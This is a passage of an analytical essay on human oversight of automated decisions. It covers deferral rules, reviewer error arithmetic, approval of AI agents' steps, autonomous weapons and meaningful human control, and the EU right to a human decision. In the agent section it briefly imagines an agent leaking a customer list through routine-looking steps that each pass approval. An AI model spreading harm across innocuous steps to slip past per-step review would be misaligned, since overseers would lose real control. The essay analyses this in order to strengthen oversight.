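Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe exactly what a person can change by using the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that follows fixed rules but at certain points sends a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continues with whatever answer comes back. Here the oracle is a person who, despite the name, need not be right, or even consistent from one day to the next. The developer has to write the program to work as well as it can with the answers the person gives.

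Some questions that a program asks a person make no difference. All possible runs of the program can be drawn as a tree that forks wherever different answers would send the program different ways. A *real query* is a question at which the tree forks and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. If every answer leads to the same result by a different route, the query isn't real. The person can also reply with an emergency stop, which ends the run with no output, but the definition ignores that option.

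Chiodo and colleagues then distinguish three arrangements:

- *Trivial monitoring* has no real queries. The person can stop the program or let it finish, and the program computes what mathematicians call a total function, whose output doesn't depend on the person.
- *Endpoint action* has exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. The mathematical name is a many-one reduction.
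- *Involved interaction* has more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and the program does more work after each answer. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

A route planner can work in any of these ways. If the driver enters a destination and gets a single route to take or ignore, that is trivial monitoring. If the planner offers the fastest route, the most economical one and one that passes plenty of fuel stations, the driver's choice is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver might say only that they want to visit their sibling. The planner asks when, then what they need to bring, then who else is coming, and each answer affects the next question. It may then suggest the train, or a date closer to the sibling's birthday.

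The categories do not measure how much control a person has in practice. A fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions is mathematically almost the same as one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (just over a million) routes. A driver can answer the questions in a minute or two but could never read the list. The model also does not represent time, because an oracle answers instantly. A reviewer with a week to decide and an operator with half a second can therefore get the same label, even though delay determines whether a pilot's control loop is stable. Chiodo and colleagues cover late warnings and short reaction times separately, in a list of ways that such arrangements fail.

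An endpoint action can also become trivial monitoring without any change to the software. If a loan officer approves every application above a certain score and refuses every one below it, the score alone determines the result. Poland's clerks, who rarely overrode the computer, may have come close to this.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where possible. To ask a real question, the program has to put some of its work into a form that a person can understand, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. But they argue that this makes responsibility harder to assign. An investigator can point to a single choice made at the end, whereas it is difficult to isolate one choice after forty exchanges, because each answer has shaped the next question and each question has shaped how the person sees the case. They say the trade-off between explaining a result and assigning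 responsibility for it is unavoidable.

Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" seems too strong for the simpler cases. If the questions are fixed and the answers were logged, an investigator can change one answer, rerun the program and see whether the result changes. The trade-off is harder to avoid when the questions depend on earlier answers, because the second run may reach questions the person was never asked, and the log won't contain answers to them.

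Blame that is easy to assign can also be unfair. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues classify the car's human oversight as trivial monitoring. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for most of that time, and first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who was looking down, allegedly at a phone, faced criminal charges, but the company did not. The operator was clearly the person at the wheel, but may not have been the one best placed to prevent the death.

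### Which cases should reach a person?

A deferral rule passes some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the machine. The standard starting point is Chow's rule, from work that C. K. Chow published between 1957 and 1970. Let a wrong decision cost 1 and a referral cost c, and let p be the probability that the right answer is yes. Deciding "yes" then costs 1 − p on average, and deciding "no" costs p. The cheapest policy is to:

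- decide "yes" if p is above 1 − c,
- decide "no" if p is below c,
- refer the case to a person if p is anywhere between.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example, which would fit a £100 mistake and a £20 review. The machine outputs "yes" only when p is above 0.8. At p = 0.7, a "yes" would cost £30 on average, so the £20 review is cheaper.

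*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons a model may need help. A case can be ambiguous, as when two loan applicants have identical records but only one will repay. More data of the same sort won't resolve that ambiguity. Or a case can be novel, unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule relies on the model's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong for a novel case, so the model can be confident about exactly the cases it should refer to a reviewer. One remedy is a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data before it reaches the model.

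Chow's rule also charges the same price for every referral, as if the person were equally good at all of them. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) explains why uncertainty alone is a poor trigger: referring a case helps only if the expert handles it better than the model. Methods known as "learning to defer" therefore estimate the expert's performance too. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the rule that minimises errors:

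refer the case if P(the expert is right) ≥ P(the machine's best answer is right)

A model might be 60% sure about each of two X-rays. One is blurred, and a radiologist would be right only 55% of the time. The other shows the results of an old operation that the radiologist has information about and the model doesn't, so the radiologist would be right 90% of the time. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule refers both X-rays, while the newer rule refers only the second. The newer rule would also refer an X-ray on which the model is 95% sure and the radiologist would be right 97% of the time, because this version doesn't take the radiologist's time into account.

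People also get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' method gives the deferral rule a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were right, so it can refer fewer cases when the expert is making more mistakes. It outperformed rules that assume the expert's accuracy is constant in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts were simulated. For the method to work, someone must find out whether the expert was right, which may take years for a loan.

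Under any of these rules, a person is in the loop only for the referred cases, so the cut-offs determine how much human control there is. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) treats setting two such cut-offs as the practical problem. It notes that finding the best classifier and deferral rule together is NP-hard in general, even for simple linear models, so no known method solves every instance of the problem efficiently.

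Deciding which losses to count is harder. A wrongly refused benefit may leave the agency with one appeal to handle and the claimant without a month's rent. The formula works with either the agency's losses or the claimant's, but an agency that counts only its own will find reviews expensive by comparison and refer few cases.

### When review reduces errors

It is tempting to think that a second pair of eyes can only help. Take 10,000 yes-or-no cases and a machine that gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every case, catches 60% of the machine's errors, and wrongly overturns a small share of its correct answers. (These figures are illustrative.)

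| | No review | Reviewer overturns 3% of correct answers | Reviewer overturns 1% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| New errors from the reviewer | 0 | 294 | 98 |
| Total errors | 200 | 374 | 178 |

A reviewer who wrongly changes 3% of the machine's correct answers nearly doubles the number of errors, despite catching most of the machine's mistakes, because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

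To find the break-even point, let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review removes d × e errors per case and adds w × (1 − e). It reduces errors when

d × e > w × (1 − e), or equivalently w < d × e / (1 − e)

With the figures above, w must be below 0.6 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1.2%.

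In other words, more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. The 3% reviewer overrides the machine 414 times and is right 120 times, or 29% of the time. The 1% reviewer overrides it 218 times and is right 55% of the time. An organisation can test this fairly easily by having someone check a sample of the overrides, without searching thousands of approved cases for missed errors.

The condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves. If the machine were wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer could overturn up to 6.7% of correct answers and still help, but only up to 0.3% if it were wrong 0.5% of the time. A software upgrade can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, even if the reviewer works exactly as before.

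Some errors also matter more than others. Suppose the reviewer catches missed cancers but adds unnecessary follow-up scans. If a missed cancer is k times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the condition becomes k × d × e > w × (1 − e). The 3% reviewer then does more good than harm if k is above 2.45, and most people would put k much higher.

Deferral can make the same reviewer useful even when all errors count equally. If the machine refers only its 1,000 most doubtful cases, and these contain 150 of its 200 errors, the reviewer catches 90 of them and wrongly overturns about 26 correct answers. That leaves 136 errors, including 50 in the 9,000 cases that nobody reviews, compared with 374 under full review. At two minutes a case, the work also falls from 333 hours to 33. These figures optimistically assume that the reviewer does as well on doubtful cases as on ordinary ones.

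These calculations depend on an agreed right answer, so someone has to choose a standard before anyone can count the reviewer's mistakes. Poland's statute used each person's needs as the standard, while the formula used fixed shares. If a clerk moved a jobseeker out of the third profile because the person plainly needed training, the change was a correction under the statute but could be an error under the formula.

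### Approval at every step

An AI agent may take dozens of actions on one task, and the usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve each one. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, says there should always be "a human in the loop with the ability to deny" the use of a tool. This may be more than trivial monitoring, because an agent that is denied a tool can look for another way to finish the task, so a refusal can change the result as well as stop an action.

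Small risks add up over many steps. If a task has 50 steps and each has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 39%. A reviewer who catches 60% of harmful steps brings that down to 18%. If the reviewer also refuses 3% of harmless steps, the agent gets one or two needless refusals per task.

That calculation assumes that the harm is visible in a single step, but often it isn't. An agent might copy a customer list into a temporary folder, change the folder's sharing settings an hour later, and then email someone a link. Each request could look routine. Mitchell and colleagues point out that to approve steps properly, a user has to track the agent's whole plan, current state and past actions, and that existing interfaces don't support this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that prompts can also be too technical or come after the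 decision that mattered.

One response is to have people approve larger units of work, such as plans. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The gap is consistent with people thinking harder about plans, but users may also reject a plan because they would like a different one. The agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it.

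Anthropic, by contrast, has moved away from having people approve individual steps. In August 2026 it made an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, after tests in which the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Manual approval returns if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is a deferral rule in which a second program determines when a person must approve actions. For most steps, the user has moved from being in the loop to being, at best, on the loop.

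Agents can also decide for themselves when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on scenarios such as clearing out a downloads folder, where the agent can move a file to the trash, which is reversible, or delete it permanently. The benchmark distinguishes questions that ask for a fact, such as "Which of these two reports do you mean?", from questions that ask for permission, such as "May I delete this permanently?" In the terms used earlier, only a request for permission calls on the user's authority.

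All ten models were more likely to ask for permission when judging a proposed action than to ask the user any question when carrying out the same task with tools. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rates were 47.5% and 4.2%. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But when Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit written rule, they applied it almost perfectly.

This favours rules that do not depend on the agent's sense of when to ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent ask a human when its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds a set budget. The threshold is Chow's idea again. The other two conditions apply however confident the agent is, but somebody must list the irreversible actions and set the budget.

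When several agents put their questions to the same person, a question from one agent delays the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a manager whose agents each handle a purchase and lack some detail that may be in old records. If the detail has an even chance of being there, and one search finds half of what is there, the first search succeeds 25% of the time. After one failure the next search succeeds 17% of the time, and after two failures 10%, so at some point it is better to ask the manager than to search again.

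The best time for an agent to ask the manager a question depends on more than the agent's uncertainty. An agent with other work can sometimes gain by asking early, because it can carry on while it waits. The manager should consider all the questions in the queue when choosing which to answer first, and Wang and colleagues prove that no method of ranking them agent by agent is always optimal. Their model assumes the manager's answers are always correct, so it covers how to use the manager's limited attention, but not how good the manager's judgement is.

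### When checking means doing the work again

In the review arithmetic, d, the share of errors that the reviewer catches, was a fixed number. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that general-purpose AI undermines the conditions that make catching errors possible. They write about policing, where forces are starting to use language models to draft reports, summarise evidence and triage cases.

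An older, narrow tool produces a risk score or a possible facial match, with an error rate that someone has measured. The officer adds information the tool lacks, such as knowledge that the suspect was in hospital on the day of the crime, and decides whether the output makes sense in context, rather than checking the calculation. As in the example of the X-ray and the old operation, the person is useful because they know something the model doesn't.

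A language model that summarises a case file does the analysis the officer would otherwise do. To spot a mistake in the summary, the officer has to know what a correct one would contain. Relins and Birks argue that an officer who already knows this didn't need the model, and one who doesn't has to read the file and repeat the work. They conclude that for many such tasks a force can't have both the full time saving and meaningful human oversight. Fluent prose makes oversight harder because it reads like a competent colleague's work, whereas a score looks like something to evaluate. The model can also give a plausible justification that doesn't reflect how it reached its conclusion.

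Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so this claim is too strong for review in general. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a minute, for example. Chiodo and colleagues make a related point about arrangements in which a person can abort a task. Recognising a problem, they say, takes less skill than fixing it. If a summary cites a page for every statement, an officer can check those statements without reading the whole file.

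The argument is much stronger for omissions. Suppose a summary of a domestic incident accurately reports everything that happened that night but leaves out two earlier calls to the same address. Every sentence passes the check, but a supervisor who relies on the summary may decide not to refer the family for protection. To notice the gap, somebody has to read the rest of the file or search it without relying on the summary. Automatic tests don't fully solve this problem even for software, where checking ought to be easiest. Relins and Birks cite work in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

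They recommend that forces prefer narrow tools where these are adequate, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers can evaluate them on specific policing tasks. A force that rejected the pause could still have officers read the complete file for one in twenty summaries, chosen at random, before they see the AI's version. This would keep most of the time saved and let the force estimate how often its summaries omit something important. It would not help the families in the unchecked files, or the officers who sign those summaries and may have to answer for omissions they had no practical way of seeing.

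## The view that a responsible person must decide: weapons and meaningful human control

It is unfair to make a police officer answer for a gap in an AI-written summary that no practical check would have revealed. If the decision were whether to kill somebody, many people would call the arrangement unacceptable. They hold that some decisions must be made by a person who understands what they are deciding and can answer for it afterwards. On this view, a weapon could be fast, stable and accurate and still be wrong to use, because no such person made the decision.

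The law of war supplies one argument for this view. Soldiers may not target civilians or people who are surrendering, and they may not attack even a lawful target if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive", so somebody has to weigh the harm against the gain. Another argument is based on dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report that most legal and moral codes assume that a human being makes the decision to take a life.

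Neither argument is decisive. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could one day follow the law of war better than frightened, angry or exhausted soldiers, partly because a robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself. If he is right, the legal argument may favour the machine. The argument from dignity would also count against much older weapons, since a gun crew that shells a map square has not considered any of the people in it. A third argument, about responsibility, is harder to answer with better engineering because it doesn't depend on how often the machine makes mistakes.

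### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). If an ordinary machine hurts someone, either the operator misused it or the manufacturer built it badly, and people know roughly whom to blame. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways neither of them could have predicted. It is usually unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control, so there may be some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

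Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines a robotic aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would develop its own ways of choosing targets. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose this target and could not have predicted it. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for each death in it, so he concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

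One reply is that the commander chose to release an unpredictable weapon and can answer for that choice, much as the owner of a vicious dog answers for letting it off the lead. This reply handles reckless commanders better than careful ones. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon picks a wrong target once in 1,000 attacks and orders 200 attacks. The chance of at least one wrong attack is about 18%. The commander can defend accepting that risk, but can't explain why the weapon hit one particular family's truck.

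Perhaps nobody needs to be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. When a bomb's fin fails and it lands on a farmhouse, people may call it an accident and blame no one. Sparrow's argument requires the robot's choice of target to differ morally from a broken fin, which is plausible for the sophisticated machine he imagines but less so for a drone that matches heat patterns. Alternatively, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of high enough standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does. Somebody would then face the consequences, but that volunteer may still have had no control over the attack and no explanation to give the victims, and those are a large part of what people want from a responsible person.

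### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013 through Article 36, a British campaign group, and it spread before anyone had defined it closely. The best-known definition is from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to systems that combine people and machines, and proposed two necessary conditions:

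- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons change, its behaviour changes too.
- *Tracing*: the system's action leads back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who was in a position to understand what the system could do and that others could rightly hold them to account for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve the action when it happens, so meaningful human control is not the same as having a human in the loop.

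A targeting case in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) shows how the conditions work. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks that having the drones hunt for the tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that if the swarm then violated the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the strike was responsible.

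Suppose the commander approved the strike because the tanks were advancing across open country with no civilians nearby. One tank has since parked beside a clinic, and the crew of another has climbed out with their hands up. The test for tracking is whether the drones would behave differently because of these changes. A swarm that recognises only the outline and heat of a tank would still attack, so it fails. A swarm that breaks off when the formation scatters passes, at least in this case, although it cannot recognise a clinic. A crude rule that keeps a weapon inside the situation its commander approved can therefore track reasons that the machine cannot represent.

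The test for tracing is whether some person had the right understanding. The commander knew the battlefield but may not have known what the drones do when a formation scatters. An engineer at the manufacturer knew that, but may have assumed that mistakes in the field were the army's responsibility. If each had only half of the understanding and nobody had all of it, tracing fails. A good briefing for the commander could fix this without changing the software.

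| When the tanks scatter, the swarm | Did the commander, or anyone else, understand that it would? | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacks any tank in the area | Yes | Fails | Holds |
| attacks any tank in the area | No | Fails | Fails |
| breaks off | Yes | Holds | Holds |
| breaks off | No, a software update added the rule | Holds | Fails |

If the swarm attacks any tank and the commander knew it would, someone is clearly to blame, but the weapon is still not under meaningful human control. If the swarm breaks off its attack and the commander knew it would, both conditions hold, even if the enemy has jammed the radio link and no person can intervene. By contrast, an operator who has three seconds to approve each target from a blurred thermal image is in the loop, but probably can't tell whether a crew is surrendering.

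The word "relevant" is a weak point in the definition. A swarm could respond perfectly to a commander who wants to terrorise a town. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that the commander's reasons are not moral ones, but then somebody has to decide which reasons count, and officers, lawyers and the town's residents may disagree. Tracking is also a matter of degree, because no weapon responds to every reason that could matter. Once somebody has told engineers which differences should change the result, they can at least test tracking by staging the same attack with and without a clinic or a surrendering crew.

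### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses a different standard from "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard concerns what the design allows, and a commander can exercise judgment early, by choosing where, when and why to release a weapon, without controlling what it does later. A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate such weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

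The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clearing up such ambiguities when it revised the text. Tan considers "meaningful human control" just as ambiguous. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but less fair of the version with tracking and tracing.

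The directive's more detailed rules partly meet those two conditions. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. If the brigade commander intended to hit only the formation in the open, this rule would stop the swarm from hunting scattered tanks. The controls must show operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and the armed services must certify that operators have had the right training. The training helps with tracing, because a trained operator can understand what the weapon will do.

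Senior officials also have to approve most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before it enters service, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and acquisition must approve it. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles by intercepting incoming attacks. The directive does not cover landmines at all.

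None of this sets a minimum of human involvement below which a weapon is illegal. When the Pentagon released the revised text, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Many supporters of meaningful human control want such a prohibition, so this disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on what "appropriate" meant.

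America's allies mix the two vocabularies. British policy uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", while a related document from the same ministry uses "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army. Two governments that argue over which phrase to adopt may therefore differ less, or more, than their wording suggests.

The American standard may also be changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive's 2023 wording, and Tan described a 90-day window for the review. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee then approved a draft law that spells out what "appropriate" judgment requires. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record the data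 and logic behind each choice of target, which would make tracing much easier after a mistake. The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Its passage through Congress was uncertain, since the House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. By then the Pentagon was in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over the use of the company's models in such weapons.

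### The 2026 negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Before the November 2026 review conference, the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed that states negotiate a treaty and finish a draft by 2028. A few days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) took the vote as a sign of broad support for controls.

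The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November with a weaker result. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, and only afterwards will states decide whether to make it binding. The final night's bargaining was largely about single words. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), which is critical of both countries, recounts that a draft from about 2 a.m. still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

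The main positions were as follows:

- *Russia* argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. It objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so diplomats carried on informally, as Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, explains.
- *The United States* wanted voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.
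- *The treaty's supporters* said that the authors of the existing law had not had automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to the legal news service Jurist.
- *The International Committee of the Red Cross* had asked for binding rules within a year. It regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

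Some governments took middle positions. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. Several of the treaty's supporters softened their demands in the last hours for fear of leaving with nothing. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, defended the result as real progress.

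The dispute in Geneva was mostly about whether new rules should bind states, much less about whether a person should decide. A government can endorse human judgment in a speech while opposing every rule that would let others check for it. The experts could still write a useful definition by 2028, but any member can block it from becoming binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate outside the convention. That would avoid the veto, though Russia and the United States could decline to join. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. In early December, Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported on an internal memo that sets near-term deadlines for it.

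### When the nearest person takes the blame

An organisation can satisfy a rule that someone must be responsible simply by appointing someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes this objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as Three Mile Island, where misleading instruments contributed to the operators' mistake, and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where the autopilot suddenly disengaged and left the pilots to handle a confusing situation.

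The death of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian Uber's test car hit in March 2018, has become a standard example. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber had not designed the car's software to allow for pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movement, so it kept failing to predict her path. Uber had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Some months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

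In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

This case seems to fit Elish's description, but Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition suggests, with working brakes, a steering wheel and several seconds to react. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named this inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against the complacency that automation encourages, as well as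 Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

One reply to Elish is that the nearest person is sometimes at fault. Blame is not a fixed amount, so Vasquez's fault does not reduce Uber's. The Tempe case was unfair mainly because of who was prosecuted. Another reply is that the prospect of blame gives operators a reason to pay attention, but this helps only when attention could have prevented the harm, and it would have done little for an operator who had half a second to react.

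Defenders of meaningful human control have a better answer, because the tracking and tracing conditions both count against making the operator a moral crumple zone. Tracking requires a system to respond to relevant reasons, such as a person crossing the road, and Uber's software could not reliably respond to pedestrians away from a crossing. Tracing leads to Vasquez, who knew that the job was to watch the road, but also to the engineers who chose the one-second delay and the managers who removed the second crew member. The engineers and managers were better placed to understand the system's limits. A token supervisor without the time or knowledge to intervene would not satisfy tracing.

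That defence works better in theory than in practice. Prosecutors do not work from tracking and tracing, and it is much easier to prove that one person was watching a phone than to show which of many design meetings led to a death. A legislature can change this by shifting responsibility in advance. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself, and a company is responsible instead. Armies have no close equivalent. The senior officials who sign off under Directive 3000.09 are easy to identify, but they approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before an officer uses it to attack a particular group of tanks.

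### Responsible to whom?

Even if each of an army's weapons responds to the right reasons in battle, and each strike leads back to an officer who understood it and had time to stop it, the army may still be invading a country that its government had no right to attack. The law of war deliberately separates how soldiers fight from whether the war is lawful, so soldiers who follow its rules in an unlawful invasion do not commit a war crime just by taking part. The philosopher Michael Walzer defended this separation, while Jeff McMahan argues that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause do wrong even when they obey every rule. If McMahan is right, tracking should perhaps also cover the reasons for the war, which no one designs drones to respond to.

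It also matters whom the officer answers to. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that Trump's June 2026 memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command, with no role for outside regulators. Under that arrangement, an officer could fully and honestly explain the strike near the clinic to a general who had no right to order it, and the patients would have no part in the process.

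## The view that people have a right to a human decision: data protection and AI law

European data protection law starts from the person affected by a decision rather than the person making it. On this view, a bank, employer or welfare office that lets a computer decide something important about someone owes that person human involvement, even if the computer makes fewer mistakes.

The idea that people have a right to a human decision dates back to at least 1978, when a French law forbade courts to base a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. In the early 1990s, while drafting the EU's first data protection directive, the European Commission warned that officials might give a computer's result too much weight because it looked objective.

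### What the person is owed

Dignity is perhaps the vaguest reason people give for a right to a human decision. The argument is roughly that a lender that rejects someone by formula treats them as data rather than as a person it could talk to. But a clerk who adds up points on a printed form does much the same, so dignity can't simply require that a human be present.

The computer scientist Reuben Binns gives a more exact reason in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020). He argues that only human judgment can do individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. Suppose a lender's model groups a woman with 100 past applicants who had the same income and the same three missed payments. Thirty of them defaulted, so the model estimates her risk at 30%. But she missed the payments because she was in hospital. The lender could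 add a box for hospital stays, but that would only put her in a smaller group, and other applicants will have reasons that no box covers.

One objection is that people generalise too. An experienced loan officer who believes the hospital story is relying on earlier customers with similar stories. Binns's argument is also out of date in one respect, because a language model can now read the woman's letter and take her illness into account without a box for it. A defender can reply that whoever makes an exception must also answer for it, but this reply relies on the separate argument for having a responsible person. Binns also accepts that individual justice can lead to unequal treatment, because two applicants with the same story may meet a generous reviewer and a strict one.

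Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, connect human oversight to fairness in three ways. An overseer may catch discrimination, can be held legally liable, and can bring empathy to the decision. They illustrate empathy with a teacher who talks to a student who keeps failing assignments, learns that the student is caring for siblings at home, and extends the deadlines. A system that applied the same standard to everyone would penalise the student.

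The teacher is clearly doing something valuable, though this is easier to do with deadlines than with money. If a welfare office has a fixed hardship fund, a reviewer moved by one well-written letter may give its writer money that a less articulate claimant needed more. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues more generally in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy favours the people we can see and those who resemble us.

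The chance to contest a decision is a more practical reason, and it doesn't require a human to have made the original decision. The woman with the missed payments needs to know that they counted against her, and needs someone who will listen and can change the result.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is the regulation's own example. There are three exceptions, in which a computer may decide alone:

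- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a reviewer takes a real part in the decision, the person loses these safeguards. An organisation can therefore be tempted to hire somebody to click "approve". Suppose a lender's computer refuses 1,000 applications a week. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each could confirm them all in less than three hours, and the lender could then tell the applicants that a human had decided. They would be worse off than under an openly automated decision, because they could no longer demand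 a proper human review.

As Corrêa and colleagues recount, European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that oversight is meaningful only if the person has "the authority and competence to change the decision", and they dismissed anything less as a "token gesture". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

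Poland's clerks show how hard it can be to judge whether human involvement is meaningful. They had formal authority to change a profile, and presumably many had the competence, but they changed very few. A regulator who looked only at their job description would probably have called their involvement meaningful.

### When a credit score is the decision

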